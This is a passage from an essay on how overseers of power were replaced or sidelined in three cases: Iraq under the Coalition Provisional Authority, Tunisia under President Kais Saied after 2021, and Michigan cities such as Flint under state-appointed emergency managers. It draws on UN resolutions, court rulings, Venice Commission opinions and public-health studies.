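| 1511, 16 October 2003 | It "determines" that the Governing Council and its ministers are "the principal bodies" of an interim administration that "embodies the sovereignty" of Iraq | The CPA |
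| 1546, 8 June 2004 | It endorses the formation of a sovereign interim government | The interim government, by 30 June |

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1500 (2003)* has three operative paragraphs. It "welcomes" the Governing Council as an "important step towards" a government that would exercise Iraq's sovereignty, which implies that the council did not yet exercise it. "Welcomes" is a diplomatic courtesy that confers no powers.

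Resolution 1511 went further. The Security Council passed it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to make binding decisions, and used the word "determines", the language of a ruling. In the text printed in the United Nations' *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Calls for Power to Be Returned* (2003), the careful wording applies the singular verb "embodies" to the interim administration as a whole. In the simpler press summary above that text, the Governing Council itself embodied Iraq's sovereignty. On either reading, embodying sovereignty did not mean exercising it, because the resolution's first paragraph left the CPA's powers in place until "an internationally recognized, representative government" took over.

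The resolution set no date for the return of power, calling for it only "as soon as practicable". It asked the Governing Council to provide, by 15 December, a timetable for a constitution and elections. France, Germany and Russia voted for the resolution but regretted that it had no timetable for the return of power. Britain's ambassador replied that the sponsors had wanted to avoid artificial schedules. An end date came a month later, when the CPA and the Governing Council agreed that both would be dissolved by 30 June 2004.

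The government that took over in June differed from the one the Security Council had described. Secretary-General Kofi Annan had looked forward to "an elected Government that will return Iraq to full sovereignty" (UN Security Council, 2003). Like the Governing Council, the interim government was appointed, after consultations led by the UN envoy Lakhdar Brahimi, and its prime minister, Ayad Allawi, came from that council. To compensate for the lack of an election, the Security Council endorsed the government directly in Resolution 1546 and set a deadline of January 2005 for a national vote. It also told the interim government to refrain from actions that would affect Iraq's destiny after its short term. These caretaker limits were stricter than any the Security Council had imposed on the CPA.

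Foreign troops stayed under a separate mandate, which the Iraqi government could ask the Security Council to end. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Endorses Formation of Sovereign Interim Government in Iraq* (2004), France's ambassador pointed out that the resolution did not settle who would prevail if the government objected to a sensitive military operation.

International endorsement gave the Governing Council a standing abroad that Terboven's ministers in Norway never had, and it publicly committed the occupiers to leaving. But it could not supply the consent of Iraqis, and it gave the council no way to overrule Bremer. A member who disagreed with him could appeal to public opinion or resign, but could not take the dispute to a court or a vote.

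### May an occupier remake a state?

The CPA rewrote Iraq's laws on banking, foreign investment, taxes, trade and much else. Most of these changes seem to violate the Hague rule that an occupant must respect existing law unless absolutely prevented. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, had warned Prime Minister Tony Blair in a memo of 26 March 2003 that "wide-ranging reforms of governmental and administrative structures would not be lawful" without further authority from the Security Council.

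Fox (2012), in *Transformative occupation and the unilateralist impulse*, defends the traditional rule, which he calls the conservationist principle. Under this rule, an occupant may make the changes it needs to administer the territory, and need not enforce laws that violate basic human rights. But if it passes reforms designed to outlast the occupation, it makes decisions that belong to the government Iraqis will later choose. Fox thinks this matters even when the reforms are good, because a state allowed to remake a country for benevolent reasons will usually be the one deciding whether its reasons are benevolent.

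Others argue that the rule was written for a different kind of war. Adam Roberts (2006), in *Transformative Military Occupation*, asked whether it still suited occupations meant to change states that had failed or lived under tyranny. He put the contrast crudely, writing that the traditional law assumed bad occupants in a good country, whereas recent Western thinking imagined "good occupants occupying a bad country". Some legal texts support treating a bad system differently. Britain's 1958 military manual implied that an occupant could repeal laws where the territory had no adequate legal system, and the official commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention describes the Convention's purpose as protecting people, not political institutions. Brett McGurk, a legal adviser to the CPA, went further and argued that the Hague rule was outdated.

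Fox tested McGurk's claim against the record. He counted nineteen occupations since 1945 by states acting without a UN mission, only four of which attempted a full liberal and democratic transformation: Germany, Austria, Japan and Iraq. Six others transformed the territory in illiberal ways, and nine changed little. In 1949 the United States proposed wording for the Geneva Convention that would have let occupying powers change criminal law freely, but the Soviet Union, Norway, Romania and Mexico opposed it, and it failed. Of the four liberal transformations, only Iraq's came after the Cold War. One case is weak evidence of a new custom, so Fox's argument is stronger on this point.

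The CPA could make a stronger case by relying on the Security Council. States must put their obligations under the UN Charter ahead of those under other treaties, so the Council could have displaced the Hague rule. Fox accepts that the Council has often approved the rebuilding of states after wars; he objects to one or two governments doing it alone. But Resolution 1483 is ambiguous about whether it displaced the rule. Its fourth paragraph asked the occupiers to create conditions in which Iraqis could freely determine their political future, while its fifth named the Geneva Conventions and the Hague Regulations and told everyone concerned to comply with them.

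It is hard to read a resolution as setting aside a rule that it expressly reaffirms. The resolution can reasonably be read as allowing changes Iraqis needed to form a government, such as an electoral commission, and as giving much weaker support to a new tax system. Lawyers at the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) themselves treated the rule as still in force. In an internal paper on foreigners who had entered Iraq illegally, released among the CPA's papers, they wrote that Article 43 created "a positive obligation" to respect local law.

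The argument that a dictatorship's institutions deserve no protection is most convincing for the Revolutionary Command Council and the special courts, which existed to enforce Saddam's rule. It does not apply to the audit board, which the CPA itself brought back within months. Even where the argument justifies removing an institution, it does not settle who should choose the replacement.

### Who audited the occupier

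Resolution 1483 put Iraq's oil revenue into a Development Fund for Iraq, which the CPA could spend after consulting the interim administration. An International Advisory and Monitoring Board was to approve the fund's independent auditors. According to CASI, an early draft of the board's terms, apparently American, would have let the CPA appoint the first chairman and five non-voting members, and gave the board no secretariat of its own. The final terms dropped these provisions but did not appear until October. On 16 October, almost five months after the fund's creation, the Security Council was still urging that the board be set up "as a priority".

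In January 2004 the secretary of defense, to whom Bremer reported, appointed Stuart Bowen as the CPA's inspector general, a separate overseer for American money. Bowen had recently worked in the Bush White House, which gave reason to doubt his independence, but his office became a persistent critic of the reconstruction. Its 2009 history described the CPA's plans as "maximalist", extending "from the banking system to traffic laws". An overseer chosen by the people he oversees can still act independently, though Bowen's strongest findings came after the CPA had ceased to exist.

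Iraqis also had trouble finding out what the law was. The Geneva Convention requires an occupant to publish criminal rules in the inhabitants' language before they take effect. Most CPA orders took effect when signed in English, and CASI found that the Arabic versions of three early orders appeared 153 days later. *Occupation of Iraq*, a collection of some 600 documents, includes acts that the CPA never published on its website or in the official gazette.

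### The overseers the CPA left behind

Bremer issued three orders on oversight between January and April 2004, according to the Coalition Provisional Authority's *CPA Official Documents*. Order 55 authorised the Governing Council to create a Commission on Public Integrity to investigate corruption. Order 57 placed an inspector general in each ministry, on the American model. Order 77 gave the restored audit board a new legal basis. In its preamble, which appears in the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Board of Supreme Audit*, Bremer promised to secure the board's independence while keeping its basic structure, and said he had consulted both the board and the Governing Council.

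Bremer chose the first head of the integrity commission, a judge named Radhi Hamza al-Radhi, and the first inspectors general, and gave them all five-year terms. The orders gave the legislature a role in later appointments, but until the election of January 2005 the interim cabinet was Iraq's legislature, so ministers would have been confirming their own overseers.

The long terms protected appointees from removal. An inspector whom a minister could dismiss at once would be of little use, and Iraq was about to have three governments in two years. But the long terms also let a departing foreign administrator fill offices for years after he left, and Fox thinks such lasting choices belong to a local government. A shorter first term, ending soon after the election, would have met much of this objection.

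Bremer's final decree, Order 100, was meant to ensure that later Iraqi governments would "inherit full responsibility" for his laws (Coalition Provisional Authority, 2004). Those governments could therefore also repeal the laws. The constitution that Iraqis approved in 2005 provided for the integrity commission and the audit board but did not mention the inspectors general.

Constitutional status did not protect the integrity commission. Al-Radhi left Iraq in 2007 and told a committee of the US Congress that 31 of his employees had been murdered and that Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's office had blocked cases against senior officials. Maliki's government replaced him and accused him of corruption in turn. The code of criminal procedure already let a minister stop the prosecution of his own staff, and parliament repealed that provision only in 2011. In January of that year the Federal Supreme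 Court ruled, at Maliki's request, that several independent commissions came under the cabinet's supervision, although the constitution had placed the integrity commission under parliament's. The court's interpretation let the cabinet capture the commission without changing its name, staff or legal powers.

A bomb killed the head of the audit board, Ihsan Karim, on 1 July 2004, three days after the handover to the new government. His successor, Abdul Basit Turki, stayed for about a decade, which suggests that the board was better protected than the other two bodies. But in October 2012 Maliki's government suspended the governor of the central bank and replaced him with Turki, so the country's chief auditor took charge of an institution his own board audited.

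The inspectors general fared worst. Maliki's government dismissed several of them in 2008, and critics complained that parties treated the posts as spoils. In October 2019, amid mass protests against corruption, parliament abolished the inspectors' offices. Supporters argued that the inspectors duplicated the work of the integrity commission and the audit board, and had become another layer of corruption. Those complaints had some basis, and an elected parliament was entitled to undo an occupier's order. It needed only an ordinary law to do so, because Iraq's own constitution had never provided for the inspectors.

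## Tunisia since 2021: a president replaces the overseers one at a time

Kais Saied, a retired law lecturer without a party, won Tunisia's presidency in 2019 with almost 73 percent of the vote. On 25 July 2021 he dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, citing an emergency article in the constitution. Unlike the occupiers of Norway and Iraq, he had been elected and could invoke his own country's constitution. Over the next eleven months he replaced or abolished the main bodies that could have held him to it.

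### Article 80 and the missing court

The 2014 constitution followed a revolution against a dictator, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, and its drafters tried to fence in the presidency. Article 80 let the president take exceptional measures if an imminent danger to the country's integrity, security or independence stopped the authorities from working normally. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Opinion on the Constitutional and Legislative Framework* (2022), by the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, reprints the article, which set these limits:

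- The president had to consult the head of government and the speaker of parliament first, and inform the president of the Constitutional Court.
- Parliament counted as being in permanent session. The president could not dissolve it, and its members could not bring down the government with a motion of censure.
- After thirty days, the speaker or any thirty members could ask the Constitutional Court whether the emergency should continue. The court had fifteen days to answer.
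- The measures had to aim at a return to normal government as soon as possible, and had to stop once the reasons for them had gone.

Parliament was therefore supposed to monitor the president while the Constitutional Court decided when his emergency powers had to end, but the court did not exist. The constitution had required it to be set up within a year of the 2014 parliamentary election. Parliament, the president and the High Judicial Council, which managed judges' careers, were each to choose four of its twelve judges. Parliament had to choose first, by a two-thirds majority, and in seven years its parties agreed on only one judge. In 2018 the Venice Commission's president called for the court's creation "without delay".

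In spring 2021 parliament lowered the majority required to elect the court's judges to three fifths. Saied sent the law back, and when members passed it again in May he refused to sign it, arguing that the constitutional deadline for creating the court had expired long ago. Even if he had signed, the court might not have existed by July, since the parties still had to agree on three more judges. But when he used Article 80, he knew that nobody could review his decision, and his refusal to sign had helped keep the court from being formed.

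Saied replaced or abolished the institutions in this order:

| Institution | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Decree 2021-80 of 29 July 2021 (suspension); dissolved 30 March 2022 | 217 members, elected from party lists | No parliament until March 2023, then 161 seats in single-member districts |
| Interim body reviewing bills | Decree 2021-117 of 22 September 2021 | Six members: three senior judges and three jurists named by political leaders | Nothing |
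| High Judicial Council | Decree-Law 2022-11 of 12 February 2022 | 45 members, 33 of them elected | 21 members: 12 holders of senior judicial posts and nine retired judges chosen by the president |
| Electoral commission | Decree-Law 2022-22 of 21 April 2022 | Nine members, elected by two thirds of parliament | Seven members, appointed by the president |
| Individual judges | Decree-Law 2022-35 and Decree 2022-516 of 1 June 2022 | Disciplinary hearing before the High Judicial Council | Dismissal by presidential decree |

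### Parliament and the review of laws

The National's *Tunisia in turmoil* (2021) reported that Saied announced the suspension of parliament after meeting military and security officers, and said he was acting to restore "social peace". Soldiers kept the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, out of the parliament building that night. Saied reasoned that Article 80 forbade him to dissolve parliament but did not mention freezing it. That reading defeated the rule's purpose, because a frozen parliament could not sit in permanent session or refer the emergency to a court.

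The first decree suspended parliament for a month. On 24 August Saied extended the suspension "until further notice". A month later, Decree 2021-117 let him legislate alone on subjects including electoral law, the courts and the constitutional bodies, and barred any action to annul his decree-laws. The decree cited the constitution as its authority but kept only the preamble and first two chapters in force unconditionally. The other provisions applied only where they did not conflict with the decree.

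The same decree abolished the interim body that had stood in for the Constitutional Court since 2014. The body was a weak check because it could review only bills, and only at the request of the president, the head of government or a group of members of parliament. It could never have ruled on the emergency itself, and with parliament suspended it had no bills to review. But abolishing it left Tunisia with no institution that could review whether legislation was constitutional.

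On 30 March 2022 more than half of the members of the suspended parliament met online, and 116 of them voted to cancel the exceptional measures. Saied called this an attempted coup and dissolved parliament the same day. He cited a general article on the president's role as guardian of the state, although Article 80 expressly forbade dissolution during the emergency. He then legislated by decree for almost another year.

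### The High Judicial Council

The council chose, promoted and disciplined judges, and judges themselves elected many of its members. Saied accused it of shielding corrupt colleagues and of stalling the investigation into the murders of two left-wing politicians in 2013. He first ended its members' allowances, in a decree-law of 19 January (International Commission of Jurists, 2022). On 6 February he announced that he would dissolve the council, and the next day police closed its building. He did not issue the decree-law dissolving it until 12 February, so the police had shut a constitutional body before any legal text authorised it.

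The replacement was a Provisional High Judicial Council with seven members for each of the three branches of Tunisia's judiciary: the ordinary courts, the administrative courts and the Court of Auditors, which audits public spending. According to L'Économiste maghrébin's *CSM provisoire* (2022), it was to serve until a permanent council took over. Its term therefore had no fixed end date, and when the permanent council took over depended on the president.

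Twelve of the provisional council's 21 members sat on it because they held senior posts in the judiciary. This gave the council some continuity with the ordinary judiciary, but the president also controlled appointments to those posts. He could therefore shape the council's membership without using his power to name the other nine members.

### The electoral commission

Tunisia's electoral commission (ISIE, its French initials) had run every national vote since the revolution. Its members served single six-year terms, and parliament replaced a third of them every two years. Under the decree-law of April 2022, the president appointed all seven members for four years. He chose three former commissioners directly, three judges, each from a list of three names, and a computing engineer from a list drawn up by the national computing centre.

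The provisional judicial council that Saied had created ten weeks earlier supplied the judges' names, so his control of one substitute body helped him fill the next.

The new rules also required the commission to send its annual report and budget to the president instead of parliament, and let him dismiss a member if the commission's head or five members proposed it. Decisions needed only a majority of those present. The quorum was five members, but if fewer came, a second meeting a day later could go ahead with any number. The Venice Commission calculated that the three members Saied had picked directly could take decisions alone.

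The European Union's diplomatic service had asked the Venice Commission for an opinion because the new commissioners would run a constitutional referendum on 25 July. The Venice Commission does not usually judge whether a national law breaches the national constitution, but it did so here because no Tunisian court could. It concluded that the decree-law breached the 2014 constitution, international electoral standards and Saied's own Decree 2021-117, which had promised a system based on the separation of powers. It thought abolishing the electoral commission would be better than putting it under the president, which would "maintain the fiction of an independent control".

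The foreign minister replied that the new commissioners were competent and honest, and that most had organised elections before. He added that the old commission had defects, including a lack of penalties for electoral offences. The Venice Commission disputed none of this and accepted that reform might be desirable. It objected to the president's power to appoint and dismiss the commissioners, which leaves even experienced ones exposed to pressure from him.

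The Venice Commission's most telling argument was that Saied could at least claim until April 2022 to be taking temporary measures to end a crisis, but the electoral decree-law had no end date and was not tied to the emergency. In Schmitt's terms, Saied had presented himself as a commissioner but now began to act as a founder. The Commission recommended repealing the decree-law, restoring the previous election commissioners and electing a parliament before any referendum. Saied denounced the opinion as interference, said the Commission's members were no longer welcome in Tunisia and threatened to leave the organisation.

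### Fifty-seven judges

Saied soon found even the provisional council's disciplinary powers too slow. On 1 June 2022 he gave himself the power to dismiss, based on a report by unnamed authorities, any judge or prosecutor whose conduct threatened public security or the country's higher interests. He dismissed 57 people that same night. The accusations ranged from corruption and obstructing terrorism cases to private morals. The 57 included Youssef Bouzakher, former president of the dissolved High Judicial Council, according to the International Association of Judges' *Solidarity, News and Statements about Tunisia*.

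A dismissed judge could challenge the decree only after the criminal courts had reached a final verdict on the same facts. This could take years, and a judge whose case never went to trial would never get a hearing. Saied said he was protecting the judiciary's reputation and independence. The International Commission of Jurists rejected that claim in a statement reported by The Maghreb Times' *Tunisia*. Some of the 57 judges may well have been corrupt, but the procedure gave nobody a way to determine which ones.

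The judges went on strike for several weeks. On 9 August the Administrative Court, which hears complaints against the state, suspended 49 of the dismissals despite the bar on appeals. The justice ministry did not reinstate the judges, and within days it announced criminal cases against those dismissed. Under the June decree-law, these cases delayed any full appeal. Ghaylen Jlassi of the Tunisian rights group Intersection, quoted in allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026), said that judges who defended themselves on social media also faced prosecution.

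Unlike Pakistan's removed judges, the Tunisian judges had a court order in their favour, but nobody in office was willing to carry it out.

### An outside court reads Article 80

Ibrahim Belguith, a Tunisian lawyer representing himself, challenged the emergency decrees at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union court in Arusha, Tanzania. In 2017, Tunisia had accepted the court's jurisdiction over complaints by individuals. The government argued that the case concerned national sovereignty, that Belguith had no mandate to speak for the people, and that he should have gone to the Tunisian courts first.

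On 22 September 2022, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights unanimously rejected all three of Tunisia's objections in *Ibrahim Ben Mohamed Ben Ibrahim Belguith v. Republic of Tunisia* (2022). On sovereignty, the judges answered that Tunisia had used its sovereignty to accept the African Court's jurisdiction. On local remedies, they said that only Tunisia's Constitutional Court could have heard the complaint, and it did not exist. They held that its absence also breached Belguith's right to be heard, and called a right of appeal "illusory" if the court exists in law but not in fact.

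The judges then considered whether Saied had met the conditions of Article 80. They accepted that the decrees purported to serve a legitimate aim, the normal working of the state, but found nothing on the record to show an imminent danger or the required consultations. Saied also could not have informed the president of the Constitutional Court, as Article 80 required, because the court had no president. The judges found the suspension of parliament disproportionate because the government had not shown that it tried anything milder first. They concluded that the decrees violated citizens' right to take part in government.

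The finding on danger is weaker than it appears because the government never answered Belguith's claims on this point. It could have cited a deadly wave of COVID-19, riots and a deadlocked state, and left the judges to decide whether these amounted to an imminent danger. The president's failure to inform the head of the Constitutional Court also matters little, because that court had not been set up. The reasoning on proportionality is stronger, since even a grave danger would not explain why the president had to suspend parliament, which Article 80 kept in session to oversee him.

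The judges gave Tunisia two years to repeal the decrees, return to constitutional democracy and set up an independent Constitutional Court. By the time they ruled, Saied had already replaced the constitution he was accused of violating.

### The president's case

Saied's strongest argument was that the old system had failed. Members of parliament had brawled in the chamber, and the president and prime minister had openly disputed ministerial appointments since January 2021. In July the country's COVID-19 death rate was among the highest in the world. Crowds attacked party offices on the morning of 25 July and celebrated in the streets that night. A poll by the Tunisian firm Emrhod Consulting, taken within days, found 87 percent support for his decisions. The Venice Commission reported that everyone it interviewed, including his opponents, acknowledged that the political crisis had been deep.

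The polling shows that many Tunisians welcomed the end of a deadlock, but it was done before Saied took measures such as remaking the judiciary and the electoral commission, so it can't measure approval of them. The referendum on his new constitution and the elections that followed are a better test of public support.

| Vote | Turnout | People voting |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, October 2019 | 41.7% | 2.9 million |
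| President, second round, October 2019 | 55% | 3.9 million |
| New constitution, July 2022 | 30.5% | 2.8 million |
| Parliament, first round, December 2022 | 11.2% | 1.0 million |
| President, October 2024 | 28.8% | 2.8 million |

The turnout percentages exaggerate the fall, because automatic registration in 2022 added about two million names to the rolls. The number of people who voted is a fairer measure, and it fell by about two thirds between the two parliamentary elections. Opposition parties boycotted the 2022 votes, so some people abstained in protest and others out of indifference. Saied had appointed the commissioners who reported these figures, but turnout as embarrassing as 11 percent is some evidence that they were not simply inventing results.

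Almost 95 percent of those who voted in the referendum approved the new constitution. Their yes votes represented a little over a quarter of registered voters, and the rules set no minimum turnout. Voters had less than a month to consider the text. Saied had appointed a commission under the jurist Sadok Belaïd to draft a constitution, but on 30 June he published a substantially different version, which Belaïd disowned. Saied then corrected that version in dozens of places on 8 July.

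The new constitution kept an emergency article but dropped the right to ask the Constitutional Court after thirty days whether the emergency should continue. The referendum gave Saied's rule a firmer legal basis than a decree could, but nobody had told voters what would happen if they rejected his text.

Support for Saied held up better than interest in his institutions. He received about 2.8 million votes in 2019 and 2.4 million in 2024, though the electoral commission kept most of his serious rivals off the 2024 ballot.

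### The commission at work in 2024

Seventeen people applied to run for president in 2024, and in August the electoral commission accepted three: Saied; Zouhair Maghzaoui, who had supported the 2021 takeover; and Ayachi Zammel, a businessman and former member of parliament. The commission rejected the rest for reasons such as too few valid endorsements or missing paperwork. Under the electoral law, rejected candidates could appeal to the Administrative Court, and the decision of its full bench was final.

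At the end of August the full bench ordered the commission to restore three candidates: Mondher Zenaidi, a minister under Ben Ali; Abdellatif Mekki, a former health minister; and Imed Daimi, an aide to a former president. All three could have drawn votes from groups that opposed Saied.

On 2 September Farouk Bouasker, the commission's head, announced a final list with only the original three names. He said the court had not sent its full judgments within the 48 hours the law allowed. The court replied that it had notified the commission and that its rulings were binding. Even if Bouasker was right about the deadline, a late document was a weak reason to exclude candidates whom the highest competent court had declared eligible. The commission, whose job was to organise the election, had in effect overruled the judges who supervised it. In mid-September the court again told the commission to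 comply, and warned that the legitimacy of the election was at stake.

On 27 September, nine days before the vote, parliament transferred electoral disputes from the Administrative Court to the ordinary courts. The law, approved by 116 members, assigned challenges to the results to the Tunis appeal court. Supporters argued that the Administrative Court was no longer neutral and might annul the election, which would plunge the country into chaos. The court had already ruled against the electoral commission, and such rulings often make a court look biased to people who agree with the commission. Moving the disputes after those rulings left the commission free to ignore them.

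The 2024 law moved electoral cases to the ordinary courts, whose judges were the most exposed to the government. The provisional judicial council's chamber for those courts had lacked a quorum since October 2023, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Tunisia* (2026), and the justice ministry was managing the judges' careers itself.

Police arrested Zammel on the day the commission confirmed his candidacy, and during the campaign courts convicted him several times of forging endorsements. He stayed on the ballot while in prison and received 7 percent of the vote. Saied won with almost 91 percent.

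Saied's appointees ran the election, but they still faced a court that he had not remade. Getting around it required a commission that would defy the court and a parliament that would comply with Saied, and both bodies owed their existence to his decrees.

### A temporary body that outlived its quorum

The provisional judicial council still officially governed judges in 2026, but much of it had stopped working. Some of its seats belong to whoever holds certain posts, and Saied had left several of those posts vacant. The chamber for the Court of Auditors lost its quorum in October 2024 and regained it only in June 2026. The chamber for the ordinary courts, by far the largest branch, still had no quorum in September 2026. The International Commission of Jurists calls this deliberate. Intent is difficult to prove, but Saied could have filled the posts at any time in three years.

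Vacancies on the council gave the government more power over judges than its control of appointments had, because even a compliant council would have had to meet, vote and record its decisions. While the council lacked a quorum, the justice ministry moved judges between courts through short administrative orders called work notes. In May 2026 the judges' association counted about 1,700 of these, according to Babnet, a Tunisian news site. The association complained that transfers had emptied some investigating judges' offices and delayed cases, and that the ministry had targeted judges for union activity or independent rulings. New ministry circulars also required judges to get permission to travel or to attend academic events.

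The association represents the people affected, and its count includes routine moves as well as punishments. A working council would also have transferred many judges. Because the ministry gave no reasons, outsiders cannot tell the routine moves from the punishments. On 26 August 2026 the ministry published a formal decree promoting 157 judges and prosecutors, but the International Commission of Jurists considers that this does not remedy thousands of informal decisions.

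According to the association, the Court of Auditors had also been without a first president since November 2022. Promotions for some judges on the Administrative Court, which had resisted the electoral commission, had been stalled since August 2024, the month the court ordered the three candidates' return. The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it.

Members of the new parliament have raised some of this openly. In the debate on the council's 2027 budget, which Babnet also reported, Mohamed Ali said that a temporary arrangement had become permanent and had widened the government's influence over the courts. Another member asked why the law that the 2022 constitution requires for a permanent council had never appeared. A third, Doha Salmi, insisted that nobody could question the judiciary's independence, but criticised the jailing of defendants before trial. Under the 2022 constitution,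 members can remove the government only by a two-thirds vote of both chambers.

Outside rulings have changed little. In 2024 the African Court repeated its order for a Constitutional Court and told Tunisia to restore the High Judicial Council within six months, allAfrica reported. The African Court later demanded a working Constitutional Court "immediately and without further delay". The 2022 constitution provides for one, made up of nine senior judges who would sit by virtue of their posts, so the president could disable that court too by leaving those posts vacant. In March 2025 Tunisia withdrew the declaration that had let Belguith bring his case, with effect a year later. By then Bouzakher had taken his dismissal to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which can find a violation but cannot reinstate a judge.

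## Michigan, 2011 to 2015: appointed managers in place of elected councils

Between 2011 and 2015 the governor of Michigan kept appointed managers in charge of Detroit, Flint and several other cities and school districts that were running out of money. In a city, the manager took over the work of the mayor and the council. Unlike Tunisia's president, the governor acted under a law the legislature had passed, the courts stayed open, and nobody changed the constitution. The state justified the appointments by saying that the managers knew about finance.

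In Flint, one manager switched the city to river water in April 2014, and his successor refused to switch back when the council voted to do so. The water raised lead levels in children's blood. It probably also contributed to an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, that killed twelve people.

### A law the voters rejected

Michigan had appointed financial managers for insolvent cities since 1988. Under Public Act 72 of 1990, a state board chose the manager after the governor declared a financial emergency, and the manager's authority covered finances. *Phillips, et al. v. Snyder, et al* (Rogers, 2016), the federal appeals ruling on the later laws, lists Flint, Pontiac, Hamtramck and the Detroit schools among the places that had such a manager.

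Rick Snyder, a Republican and former computer executive, became governor in January 2011. By mid-March the Michigan Legislature had passed *House Bill No. 4214* (2011), which took immediate effect as Public Act 4. The act extended managers' authority from finance to all of local government and let them cancel union contracts.

Opponents of Public Act 4 collected more than 200,000 signatures for a referendum. They had to go to court to get it onto the ballot, because supporters of the law claimed the petition's heading was in too small a typeface. Certification of the petitions in August 2012 suspended Public Act 4 and revived the 1990 law, and state officials promptly reappointed every manager under that law. In November, about 53 percent of voters rejected Public Act 4.

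Seven weeks later Snyder signed a replacement, the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 436* (2012). It appropriated $780,000 and another $5 million to run the scheme and pay for managers and consultants. Michigan's constitution does not allow referendums on laws that appropriate money for state institutions, and in 2001 the state's supreme court had applied that rule to a gun law with a $1 million appropriation. Opponents therefore could not suspend the act by petition, though they could still propose their own law by initiative, which takes more signatures.

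The act's appropriations had a practical use, since the state now paid the managers' salaries. But the legislature could have put the money in its annual budget instead, which would have let voters decide again.

### How a city came under a manager

The Michigan Legislature listed eighteen events that could start a review of a city's finances, including a missed payroll, an unpaid pension contribution and a credit rating of BBB or lower from a single agency. The state treasurer could also start a review at his sole discretion. If a state loan board then found "probable financial stress", the governor appointed a review team, which had sixty days to report. The governor decided whether an emergency existed.

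The council could appeal the governor's finding to the Michigan Court of Claims if two-thirds of its members voted to do so. The court could overturn the finding only if the evidence did not support it or the governor had abused his discretion.

Under the new act, a city in a confirmed emergency had seven days to choose one of four options: an agreement with the state treasurer, a manager, mediation with its creditors, or bankruptcy. This choice was the main concession to the voters who had rejected Public Act 4. Flint and Detroit never got to choose, because the act kept their existing managers in office.

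The governor appointed the manager and could dismiss him at will. A manager needed five years' experience and expertise in business, finance or public budgets, and did not have to live in the city. His powers were extensive:

- The mayor and council could use the powers of their offices only if the manager agreed in writing or the act said otherwise. They also lost their pay unless he restored it.
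- He could set the budget, cancel contracts, sell city property and pass ordinances.
- He could replace the members of any city board or commission, and he hired the auditor who examined the city's financial controls.
- He could not impose new taxes without a public vote, or sell a utility that supplied light, heat or power without the voters' approval. The act set no such condition for changing the source of a city's drinking water.

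The council had a limited say over cancelling union contracts, borrowing, and transfers of property or functions worth at least $50,000. It could object within ten days, but then had to propose an alternative with "substantially the same financial result". The state loan board chose between the two. The council therefore could not insist on spending more to avoid a risk.

After a manager had served eighteen months, two thirds of the council could remove them, with the mayor's approval if the mayor had veto power. The eighteen months restarted with each new manager. Flint had four managers between 2011 and 2015, and none served eighteen months under the new act, so its council never gained the power to remove one. Detroit's council did, and in September 2014 it voted to end its manager's tenure when the city left bankruptcy.

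### Who chose the river

Flint had bought treated Lake Huron water from Detroit since the 1960s, at rising prices. In March 2013 its council voted to join a new regional pipeline that would draw from the same lake and take about three years to build. The vote did not settle where the city would get its water in the meantime, though Snyder's defenders later cited it as local support for using the Flint River.

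| Date | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Join the new pipeline | Council, 7–1, with the manager's and state treasurer's approval |
| June 2013 | Hire engineers to prepare Flint's own plant for river water | Manager Ed Kurtz |
| April 2014 | Start using the river | Manager Darnell Earley |
| October 2014 | Stay on the river after the governor's aides suggested returning to Detroit's water | Earley |
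| January 2015 | Decline Detroit's offer to reconnect the city without a fee | Manager Jerry Ambrose |
| March 2015 | Return to Detroit's water | Council, 7–1; Ambrose refused |
| April 2015 | Accept a $7 million state loan that barred a return without state approval | Ambrose |

The river water was more corrosive than Detroit's. The state's Department of Environmental Quality wrongly advised that Flint did not yet have to add a chemical to control corrosion, and old pipes began to shed lead and iron. Within weeks, residents complained about the water's colour, smell and taste. In October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant because it corroded parts.

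In March 2015 the council voted to return to Detroit's water. Ambrose called the vote incomprehensible, arguing that Detroit's water would cost more than $12 million a year and was no safer. The elected mayor, Dayne Walling, also opposed a return, according to WFNT's *Flint City Council Votes for Return to Detroit Water* (2015), a local radio report. An elected government would have been divided and might also have kept using the river for a while, but the council's vote would have counted.

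In *Council Update January 2015*, Ambrose (2015) told council members that his main task was to return the city to home rule. He left at the end of April, but Flint still did not control its water supply. Under Public Act 436 the council could not revise a manager's orders for a year after he left, or amend his two-year budget without the state treasurer's approval. The terms of the loan were another obstacle. The governor's task force later found that Earley and Ambrose had "effectively precluded a return" to Detroit's water (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2016).

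### Lead and Legionnaires' disease

Findings by two outsiders forced officials to act. The Michigan Civil Rights Commission's *MCRC Executive Summary* records that on 27 August 2015 Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, reported very high lead levels in the water. On 24 September Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at a Flint hospital, reported high lead levels in children. State health officials first disputed her figures, then confirmed them on 1 October. Flint returned to Detroit's water on 16 October, nearly seven months after the council's vote.

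In a 2016 study in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Hanna-Attisha and colleagues compared blood tests of children under five from January to mid-September 2013, before the switch, with tests from the same period in 2015. Among Flint children, the share with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, then the federal reference level, rose from 2.4 to 4.9 percent, or from about 18 of 736 children to about 36 of 737. In the neighbourhoods with the most lead in the water, the share rose from 4.0 to 10.6 percent. It did not change significantly among children outside the city, whose water had stayed the same.

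Later researchers mostly accept that lead levels rose but dispute by how much. Sammy Zahran and colleagues estimated an average increase of about 0.5 micrograms per decilitre, or a fifth of the earlier average. According to *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* (2024), which favours this estimate, the increase was similar to the usual rise in Flint from winter to summer, and other sources such as paint and soil still contributed more lead than water did. *Children's Blood Lead Seasonality in Flint, Michigan (USA)* (Laidlaw, Filippelli and colleagues, 2016) also examined the hazard from soil. Hanna-Attisha's study compared the same months in different years, so seasonal variation cannot explain its result.

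The increase also interrupted a long decline. *Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* reports that the share of Flint children under six at or above the reference level fell from 5.42 percent in 2011 to 1.85 percent in 2019, despite a rise in the summer of 2014.

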